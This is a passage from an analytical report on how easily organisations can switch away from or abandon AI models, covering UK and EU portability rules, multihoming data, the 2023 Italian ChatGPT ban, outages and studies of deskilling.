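The investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow the CMA to impose binding rules on them. The board chose voluntary measures instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the two companies promised in March 2026. British customers would have at least 180 days to move their data without egress fees, and could do so even if they were leaving only one service. The companies would also connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and set up a way for competitors to ask for better links between services.

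When the CMA reviewed progress six months later, both companies had dropped the fees and begun connecting their data centres, but the CMA still wanted it to be easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems from one cloud to another (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the CMA did not rule out a full investigation. In November it asked developers how easily they could switch and how they used two tools, one for controlling who has access to a system and one for running applications across many machines (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

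Critics think regulators began with the wrong barrier. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to address how large providers bundle their products. The CMA's figures partly support them because the average fee was small, but the waiver could still matter to the few customers with very large fees.

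The fee waiver gives the CMA a way to test whether fees were keeping customers from switching. If they were, switching should increase most among customers who would have paid the most to leave. If switching rises equally for everyone, or doesn't rise, something else was keeping them. The CMA already has records of how much data each customer stores and how much each customer spends, and AWS and Microsoft have agreed to tell it how many customers take up the new schemes, so much of the information should be available.

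### What AI users can take with them

The Data Act has no separate category for AI. An AI service falls under the switching rules if it meets the definition of a data processing service. Roughly, such a service gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink with their needs. A model that runs on the supplier's servers, and for which the supplier charges by use, appears to fit. A supplier might object that its customers buy answers rather than computing resources, and the courts may have to decide.

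If the Act does apply, the hospital can take the data it put into the service and the data that came out, but not the supplier's intellectual property or trade secrets. It would get its prompts, past summaries and doctors' corrections. It probably would not get the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, even if the doctors' corrections had helped to adjust them.

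OpenAI already lets users download their ChatGPT conversations, and Anthropic offers a similar export for Claude. Chatbots also store *memories*, which are notes about a user that carry over from one conversation to the next. The GDPR right to data portability is harder to apply to these. A penicillin allergy that the user mentioned is data the user provided, but a note that the user seems worried about money is the model's inference and may fall outside the right.

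Anthropic's method for importing memories doesn't require a common format. New users paste a prompt into their old chatbot asking it to write out what it remembers about them, then paste the reply into Claude. This takes a few minutes, but users have to trust the old chatbot's account of what it has stored, which may have gaps. The method also works only while the old chatbot is running. If a regulator had the chatbot switched off overnight, users who had not already made a copy could not transfer their memories this way.

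The same problem could affect organisations. The Data Act gives a departing customer at least 30 days after the move to retrieve its data, but this rule was designed for customers that choose to leave a working service. A regulator that orders a model out of use should separately require the supplier to keep customers' data available after the model stops.

Portability rules treat data as useful if another supplier's software can read it. A hospital that had to go back to human work would need different things, as the table shows.

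| What the hospital has built up | To use another model | To go back to human work |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and past summaries | Copy them | Use them as they are, if staff can find and read them |
| Prompts | Copy, test and reword them | Adapt them as instructions for clerks |
| Doctors' corrections | Copy them and train the new model | Use them as examples in training clerks |
| Fine-tuned weights | Usually leave them behind and train again | No use |
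| Accuracy tests | Copy the test cases and run them again | Use the same cases to test clerks |
| Links to other software | Rebuild them, unless both models use the same standard | Restore the older system |
| Staff habits | Learn how the new model responds | Relearn how to do the work |

The links may become easier to move. Both AWS and Microsoft now support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software, and the CMA thinks such standards may in time help customers switch. It also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least somewhat. The hospital would still have to run its accuracy tests and retrain its staff.

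An export can meet the legal standard and still be useless to clerks, because "machine-readable" only means that software can process it. A million unsorted notes in a standard format would be almost impossible for a person to use, even though the next AI model could search them easily. A regulator assessing how easily an AI system could be abandoned could time a few clerks as they look for ten patients' allergies in the exported files without using AI.

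An organisation can switch AI products and still depend on the same company. The CMA found that many smaller suppliers of cloud software rely on other companies' infrastructure, and that Microsoft, AWS and Google have partnerships with AI developers. If two rival models run in the same data centres, switching between them protects a hospital against a fault in one model but not against an outage at those data centres.

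### Whether portability makes AI easier to abandon

Portability helps if a single model is faulty, because hospitals can move to another sooner and with less disruption. A regulator may also be more willing to order a withdrawal if it expects customers to cope. The Data Act also gives customers a right to move to their own computers. There they could run a model whose weights are public and which no supplier could switch off, but they would still be using AI.

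Portability could make it harder to give up AI altogether, because organisations that hold back for fear of being trapped may adopt it once they can switch providers more easily. The CMA presents wider adoption as a benefit, and expects that easier movement between clouds would "support greater adoption and productivity gains", especially as advanced AI spreads.

Suppose 60 offices use AI. Changing models would cost each office 5, and giving up AI would cost each one 20. A new rule cuts the cost of changing models to 2, and 20 more offices adopt AI because they no longer fear being locked into one model.

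| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Offices using AI | 60 | 80 |
| Cost if all change models | 300 | 160 |
| Cost if all give up AI | 1,200 | 1,600 |

The rule nearly halves the cost of replacing a faulty model but raises the cost of abandoning AI by a third. The increase would be smaller if the 20 late adopters had less to gain from AI than the others, which seems likely. It would be larger if the late adopters dismissed their clerks, leaving fewer experienced people for everyone to hire.

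Portability can also weaken the case for keeping fallbacks. An office might face a 10% chance each year that its model fails and a 1% chance that every model fails at once. It needs its clerks in both cases if it can't switch models, but only in the second if it can switch easily. Its managers would then reasonably spend much less on keeping the clerks, leaving the office less prepared for a failure of every model, which portability can't fix.

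There is little evidence on how large these effects are. The CMA's statement about adoption is a forecast, and organisations were taking up AI quickly before the new switching rules could have had much influence. Portability's benefit when a single model fails is more certain, and such failures are probably more common than faults that every model shares, so the possible increase in dependence is a poor reason to oppose portability. It does support requiring fallbacks separately and not letting an organisation count a second AI supplier as a fallback.

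## How often users move between AI models

Most large organisations that use AI have tried models from several companies, but few drop a supplier. The evidence comes from surveys, Microsoft's records of its cloud customers, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. Most of it concerns software developers and businesses, so it is only a rough guide to how often hospitals and ministries switch models.

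### Using several models at once

Estimates of multihoming range from just under half to more than 80%, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count. The newest comes from *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026), which compiles surveys and company announcements. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of AI chat assistants, and *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) surveyed business leaders. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) draws on Microsoft's records of the models that firms used through its Azure cloud service.

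| Source | Period | Sample | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey quoted by Costa | January 2026 | 100 executives of very large companies | Three or more model families in use or testing | 81% |
| Awan and colleagues | Late 2025 | 170 active chat users | Two or more assistants in six months | 82.4% |
| Demirer and colleagues | June 2025 | Firms using models on Azure | Two or more models in a month | Just under 50% |
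| Asoni and colleagues | May 2025 | 281 business leaders | Two or more models in the organisation | 80.4% |

The surveys probably overstate how many organisations rely on several models. A bank with 50,000 staff counts as multihoming if one team is trying out a second model. Enthusiasts are also more likely to answer. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through online technology forums, and about 80% of their respondents used AI daily. Asoni and colleagues emailed a Harvard institute's mailing list, and 0.5% of the people on it took part.

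Azure's records show actual use, but only of models on Azure, and nearly all the widely used ones at the time came from OpenAI. A firm using two models therefore often had only one supplier, and a firm that bought Claude elsewhere would not appear as multihoming.

Among firms in the records that used at least two models in June 2025, most gave more than 90% of their use to one, though a substantial share gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of these firms were experimenting. A hospital that sends 95% of its summaries to one model and 5% to another has a contract with the second supplier and has connected its software. That could save months in an emergency, but the hospital still doesn't know how the second model would handle most of its patients.

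Some firms have designed their systems so that they can change models. According to Costa, JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between outside suppliers' models, and Goldman Sachs built an assistant that works with models from four companies. Morgan Stanley chose to rely on OpenAI alone. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, also began with OpenAI alone, but added Anthropic and Google in 2025 after testing models on legal tasks. Google's Gemini was best at drafting and an OpenAI model at pre-trial analysis, so Harvey now sends different tasks to different companies' models.

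Costa uses cases like Harvey's to argue that the leading models are complements, and that firms buy several because each is best at certain tasks. If so, multihoming protects firms less than the percentages suggest. If a law firm uses one model for drafting and another for analysis, losing either model can disrupt its work. Harvey is in a better position than most because its tests also show which model is second best at each task.

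### Changing supplier

Costa reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed AI provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders in July 2025 and about 500 business decision-makers that November. With samples of those sizes, the 11% figure has a margin of error of about three to five percentage points.

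Menlo also had an interest in the result. It invests in Anthropic, which by Menlo's own figures had the largest share of companies' spending on language models in 2025, at 40%, and low switching benefits investors in a market leader. The 81% figure for multihoming comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI.

Even so, 11% is far above the rate of less than 1% a year that the CMA found among British cloud customers, or the 2–3% a year for British bank accounts. The comparison is rough, because a team might say it had switched providers when it had only moved most of its work.

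If no team did both, 77% of teams replaced their model during the year, and about six in seven of those stayed with the same supplier. That group, 66% of all teams, may matter more to a regulator because it means most customers have recent practice at moving to another version, which would help if the regulator withdrew one faulty model. Far fewer have practice at leaving a supplier altogether, as the Pentagon had to do with Anthropic.

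Market shares are a misleading measure of how much customers move between models. In Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share of corporate spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. But the market was growing very quickly, so OpenAI could have lost share without losing any customers. If total spending grew tenfold, for example, OpenAI's sales would have more than quintupled.

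### What happens when a new model appears

OpenRouter gives developers one connection to hundreds of models, so they can switch models without building a new connection. It also publishes each model's usage in *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write and that suppliers charge for. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected these figures for 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and looked at what happened to established models when a new one came out.

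Developers took up the new models quickly, and use levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival companies' models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, soon overtook the models Fradkin compared it with, but use of those models did not fall at the time, so it seems to have added to total use.

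Demirer and colleagues, whose paper replaces Fradkin's, extended the data to December 2025 and found more of both patterns. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a very large share of use within a week of its release in August 2025, partly because a popular programming app offered it free, while use of other leading models continued on its earlier trend. On Azure, by contrast, the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell steeply as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

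These comparisons assume that a release doesn't bring new customers to OpenRouter, which is doubtful. Daily use of the site grew from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. If developers moved 20 billion tokens a day from Claude to Gemini while new customers added 20 billion to Claude, Claude's total would not change and the switching would go undetected.

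Growth also makes the turnover at the top hard to interpret. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 existed in February of that year, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during the year. A 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again reports frequent changes of leader. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. All of the December 2024 use could have stayed with the same suppliers and still made up only 1.5% of the total by March 2026.

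Fradkin also reports that multihoming is common in four popular apps, two for programming and two for chat. But each app's total combines many people, so it doesn't show whether any one person uses more than one model. An app would count as multihoming even if 600 of its users only ever chose Claude and the other 400 only ever chose Gemini.

### The price gap between closed and open models

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that users often did not choose the cheapest model that does the job, although they might be expected to if they could move freely. The paper compared *closed models*, which only the developer and its partners can run, with *open models*, whose weights anyone can download. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens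 that summer, versus $0.23 for open models. These prices are for the text users send, and replies usually cost more.

At those prices, a firm that uses 100 million tokens a month would pay $186 for closed models and $23 for open ones. Switching to open models would save it $163 a month, or $1,956 a year. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, 20 hours spent testing the new model and rewording prompts would use up the first year's savings. A firm that uses a thousand times as many tokens would save nearly $2 million a year. If it stayed with closed models, that would be much stronger evidence that something was preventing it from switching.

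Users may stay with a more expensive model for reasons other than switching costs. Suppose one firm would have to spend $5,000 rewriting its software to use a cheaper open model. Another could switch in an hour, but its lawyers don't trust the model's developer with customers' data. Both firms stay and pay the same extra amount, but only the first is held back by a switching cost.

Quality explains part of the gap. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions. But some popular closed models were worse and more expensive than an open alternative. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and beat it on tests of science and programming. Nagle and Yue estimate that replacing every closed model that had a cheaper, higher-scoring open rival would save users about $25 billion a year worldwide.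 The estimate is very rough because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market.

They list switching costs, brand loyalty and lack of information as possible reasons why users stayed, but could not separate their effects. Nagle accepts that the $25 billion leaves out the cost of switching. "People build a whole ecosystem around an existing closed model", he says in Eastwood's article *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* He also cites valid concerns about reliability, regulation and security, and a mistaken belief that using an open model makes a firm's data public.

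A weak response to price is poor evidence that users are locked in, because customers respond only moderately to price even where changing supplier is very easy. Several companies often run the same open model on OpenRouter, and a customer who moves between them keeps the same model and prompts. Demirer and colleagues found that when one of these companies cut its price by 10%, use of its service rose by only about 12%. The companies differ in speed and perhaps in reliability, and OpenRouter's software makes some of the choices automatically. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, also found little relation between a model's price and how much people used it.

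Prices per token can also exaggerate what a firm would save by switching models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model priced 40% below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for input tokens and 50% below it for output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost only 29% less, because it used unusually many tokens to reach its answers.

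The 80% share for closed models is now out of date. The investor Tunguz reports that open models now account for 69.1% of the OpenRouter use he could classify. Earlier estimates differ. Nagle and Yue never found the open share above 30% between May and September 2025, while Demirer and colleagues put it at 45% in August. Still, a change this large suggests that developers on OpenRouter were not firmly locked in to closed models, although new kinds of use may account for much of the change.

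### Whether multihoming makes it easy to leave

Awan and colleagues call switching costs "negligible", at least for people who use chat assistants, since a user can open another assistant in a new browser tab. Asoni and colleagues interpret multihoming by businesses, which means using several suppliers at once, as a hedge against lock-in. If they are right, a supplier that let its customers down would soon lose them.

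One result in the chat survey suggests that people keep preferring the assistant they tried first. Users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while users who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suspect that habit explains the gap, but people who started elsewhere may have had different tastes all along. Economists face the same identification problem in studies of television and health insurance.

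Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, expects suppliers to keep their customers even when an equally good model is free to download. Customers buy a whole service, which may include office software, a trusted contract, enough computing power and a record of their past use. Share prices after the release of Kimi K3 offer some support for this view. Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly develop models, fell by 35% and 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have many other products and customers, fell by about 1%. Investors apparently thought a new rival threatened companies with little to sell besides a model, although other news also moved markets that week.

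A similar argument applies to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software. A hospital's booking agent needs access to calendars, rules about what it may change, and a memory of earlier work. Moving these to a new supplier takes effort. Small differences between models also matter more, so two models that seem interchangeable in conversation may be poor substitutes in an agent. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task without error about 82% of the time. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time does so about 54% of the time.

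Awan and colleagues are probably right about people who ask a chatbot occasional questions. Growing lock-in among organisations is plausible, but the case for it rests mostly on reasoning because nobody has yet measured how much harder memory, agents and workflow make it to leave. Asoni and colleagues themselves warn that competition could weaken as AI products depend more on each customer's own data.

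Records of ordinary switching also don't show what would happen if everyone had to leave a supplier at once. After Kimi K3's release, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. If a regulator withdrew the models of a supplier that handled 40% of all use, the remaining suppliers would have to handle 67% more use than before. They might rent the computing power that the withdrawn models had been using, but probably not immediately. A hospital with a contract and a working connection to a second supplier could still have to wait for service.

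### Users who stop using AI

Very little of this evidence concerns people who give up AI altogether. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Thirty said they would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. The last number is surprisingly high, given that free assistants would still be available, and some of the 10 would probably change their minds. Even if all of them meant it, they are people who can manage without AI while others keep it, so their answers provide little evidence about whether a hospital could give it up.

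Usage records from a service such as OpenRouter can't show whether a firm has stopped using AI. The firm's requests would disappear from OpenRouter if it went back to employing clerks, but also if it signed a contract directly with Anthropic. Researchers would have to contact the firm to find out which had happened.

JPMorgan's portal should let the bank move 200,000 employees to another supplier fairly quickly if one model fails, but the bank's choice of suppliers doesn't show how many of those employees could still do the work without AI.

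## What happens when people lose access to AI

Few people give up AI by choice, but some have lost it because a regulator blocked it, a server failed or a researcher asked them to manage without it. The most studied loss happened in Italy. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Italians had no warning of the ban and did not know how long it would last.

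ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, and people mostly used it to get answers in a chat window, so the ban shows how light users coped with losing an early chatbot. By April 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, and programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub, estimates that tools which complete a line of code raised the number of code changes by 40%, and that the agents which followed brought the total increase to 180%. Government orders have since removed much more capable models, such as Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

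### Two studies of the same ban

Two teams used public GitHub records to measure how the ban affected programmers, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italy with the change in countries that had no ban.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no clear change in Italian programmers' overall output after they lost access to AI. The programmers closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements), but the less experienced ones produced more than before. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that output fell, most of all among novices.

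| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Measure of output | Whether a programmer did any productive work that day | Number of code changes, proposed changes and new projects each week |
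| Overall effect | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Effect on the less experienced | Up 8–9% | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues think the other study's window was too short, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding and testing that take longer than four days. But their own weekly estimates don't support this explanation. Output was 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban, which covers almost the same days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, but only 0.7% lower in the third.

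The choice of measure may matter more. A programmer who makes five changes on Monday instead of ten has still worked that day, so Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure stays the same while the other team's falls by half. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions instead. Their first draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), shows how much this choice can matter. It reported that output fell by about 50% for two working days, measuring output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On an average day, only 2.4% of programmers with a listed employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Total activity and two broader measures of output showed no clear change.

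The two studies also define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group is everyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half the sample, while Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter of theirs. This difference is unlikely to reconcile the results. The newest programmers would have to have lost output while slightly more experienced ones gained it, but Bonabi and colleagues found no significant change in the middle half of their sample.

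The studies also used different comparison countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky dropped each of their comparison countries in turn and got similar results. Bonabi and colleagues chose French and Portuguese programmers who resembled the Italians in past activity, time on GitHub and programming languages. Neither approach has an obvious fault, so the disagreement will probably remain until somebody applies both measures to the same people.

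### How many people the ban affected

Many Italians got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Both studies count these users as having lost access to ChatGPT when they hadn't, so the studies probably understate the effects of losing it. Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis for the first week alone, when they expected few people to have set up a VPN, and got similar results. This is only weakly reassuring, because searches for VPNs jumped within days.

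The teams also disagree about what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues argue more convincingly that neither was available in Italy, since Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes lines of code, remained available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in other projects. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is also consistent with some programmers having switched to Copilot.

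The 6.4% fall is an average over all programmers, including those who never used ChatGPT. Suppose that 30% of them used it for work and a third of those got round the ban. Then only 20% lost access, and their output would have to fall by 32% to lower the overall average by 6.4%. That seems high for a 2023 chatbot. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI raised productivity by 15–30% in field experiments, and by less in most natural experiments. A worker who had gained 30% would produce 23% less after losing access. Either more programmers relied on ChatGPT than this example supposes, or the 6.4% is too high.

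The gain among less experienced programmers is also weak evidence about the effect of losing today's tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was misleading beginners, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Beginners may well do better without a tool like that, but they would be less likely to benefit from losing a 2026 coding agent, which makes far fewer mistakes and does much more of the work.

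The estimated loss depends heavily on which output is measured. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports a 180% increase in code changes, but increases of only 50% in projects and 30% in releases. If programmers lost their AI coding tools and returned to their earlier output, code changes would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. A regulator who wanted to know what the public would lose should look at releases.

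### What investors lost

Researchers can use share prices to estimate the ban's economic effect without measuring anyone's work. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Italian firms whose employees did many tasks that ChatGPT could do or speed up lost about 9% of their value, relative to the others, over the four weeks. Small and new firms did about 7% worse than large, established ones, according to Washington University in St. Louis. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

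Profit lost during four weeks without ChatGPT can't explain the 9% fall in these firms' value. A firm worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only 0.5% of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. The exposed firms' share prices also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have made investors doubt these firms' long-run prospects, perhaps because they expected more regulation.

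If so, the 9% fall is closer to an estimate of what permanent withdrawal would cost than anything from GitHub, but it combines the size of the loss with how likely investors thought it was. If they saw a 20% chance of lasting restrictions, a 9% fall implies that the restrictions would cost an exposed firm 45% of its value. At a 60% chance, the implied cost is 15%. The figure also includes business that investors expected Italian firms to lose to foreign rivals who still had ChatGPT. That part of the loss would disappear if every country withdrew ChatGPT together.

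*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so changes in the companies can't explain any difference between the two groups. The Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The effect was larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing, which makes it more likely that the loss of ChatGPT was the cause.

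### Outages

AI services fail fairly often, and because the failures come at irregular times, they work like small experiments. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studied ChatGPT outages during American stock market hours. Eight major ones occurred between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume was about 10% below average (Chong, *Generative AI and the stock market*), and it started to fall only about half an hour into an outage. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of news rather than to place orders. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a 5.6% fall among small investors.

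These results are good evidence that people relied on ChatGPT at a time when few had told anyone they did. They are much weaker evidence of how much people would lose without it, since an investor who waits two hours for ChatGPT to come back may make the same trade that afternoon.

Outages can also show whether people have learned anything from AI. An American software company gave its customer support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies during online chats, introducing it mostly between November 2020 and February 2021. The staff resolved about 14% more chats an hour with it, and the newest and least skilled gained the most. The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, staff who had used it for only a month worked at about their old speed, while those who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before they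 got it.

So some of the gain persisted while the tool was down, at least for a few hours, but only among staff who had followed the suggestions closely. This fits the idea that they had learned better ways of answering. The estimates are imprecise. Chats got shorter by 15–25% during outages and by only 10–15% when the assistant was working. Staff are unlikely to be faster without help than with it, so the chats during outages were probably easier. Staff also kept practicing while they had the assistant, because they handled every reply and ignored most of its suggestions. They would not get this practice if an AI agent answered customers by itself.

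### People who refuse to work without AI

Researchers could measure the effect of losing AI directly by taking it away from a random group of workers. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) rejects this design for a company where Copilot is already in wide use, partly because it would measure "the cost of losing a tool rather than the benefit of having one". That objection is fair for a company deciding whether Copilot is worth its price, but a regulator considering withdrawal needs to measure the effect of losing the tool.

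Researchers are finding it harder to recruit people for experiments that require them to do some tasks without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had 57 experienced programmers do more than 800 of their own tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. In a similar experiment in early 2025, tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. In the new experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had also been in the first experiment and 4% less for newcomers, though neither reduction was clearly different from zero.

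METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that depended most on AI. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

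Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide most of the time lost without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each, with or without AI, and the other two each take two hours with AI and 20 without. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the experiment will show no loss, although all ten tasks together take 44 hours with AI and 80 without. A survey of hospitals that volunteered to go a week without their model would have the same bias, because the hospitals that could not manage would be the most likely to decline.

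### Four days without language models

A small study from KAIST, a South Korean university, shows what people do instead of the work they can't finish. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models to avoid them for four consecutive working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. Whenever participants felt the urge to use a model, they recorded the task, their stress level and what they would do about it. The researchers interviewed each of them afterwards.

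Participants often changed the task to one they could manage. One put work off until the study was over, and another gave up organising information that a model would normally have sorted. A student who usually had ChatGPT correct her emails to her professor decided that her English didn't have to be perfect. A teacher underestimated how long it would take to find materials and had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Participants felt they were imposing when they asked other people for help, but some found it more useful than asking a model.

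Some of the work was also more satisfying. Participants said they understood it better because they had followed the reasoning themselves, and that the result felt more like their own. With less time, they had to decide which tasks mattered, and some realised they had been delegating the core of their profession. The software developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

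The study collected 200 diary entries, but the count doesn't measure how often people missed AI, because 200 is exactly the minimum the researchers required from ten people writing five entries a day for four days. They also chose participants who scored high on a test of dependence, and they did not measure how much anyone produced. One participant said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. As in METR's experiment, the work people most needed AI for was the most likely to be left out.

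Participants also knew they would get their models back on the fifth day, so they could put work off. If a hospital lowered its standards, as some participants did, its count of completed summaries would not show the change.

### Unaided skill after using AI

If people lose skill while they use AI, withdrawing it does more harm the longer they have used it. Some worrying evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2025 study at Polish clinics in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

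Sánchez regards the decline as a reason to investigate, not as proof that AI caused it. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also explain the difference. Studies in which the same doctors first use AI and then stop have been more reassuring.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of colonoscopies in which 13 Norwegian doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. It covered 5,013 examinations from before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it.

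| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors did better with AI and returned to roughly their original level without it. The experienced doctors showed no significant change. But the study can't rule out a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, the range of plausible results includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning their job, so two years of extra practice could have concealed some loss of skill.

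Experiments with other tasks show cause and effect more clearly, because researchers assign access to AI at random. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several, including studies by Shen and Tamkin on professional software engineers, by Liu and colleagues on reasoning and reading, by Contractor and Reyes on learning with an assistant, and by Fan and colleagues on essay writing. The table gives results in standard deviations where the review does. A drop of 0.4 standard deviations would move an average person from the middle of the group to about a third of the way up from the bottom.

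| Experiment | Participants | Result without AI, compared with people who had not used it |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | Software engineers learning a new code library | 17% lower (0.74 standard deviations) |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 1,222 people in several trials | 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Fan and colleagues (2025) | 117 people | No detectable difference in knowledge |
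| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 people | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

The engineers who used AI learned less and were not significantly faster. Bastani and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Bonabi and colleagues cite, also found that learners who had studied with a language model did significantly worse when they took an exam without it.

How people use AI seems to explain much of the variation in how much they lose. Engineers who delegated the work lost more than those who asked questions about it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, people who used the assistant to explain concepts kept their gains after losing access, while those who had it write text for them did not. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn and might have done better anyway.

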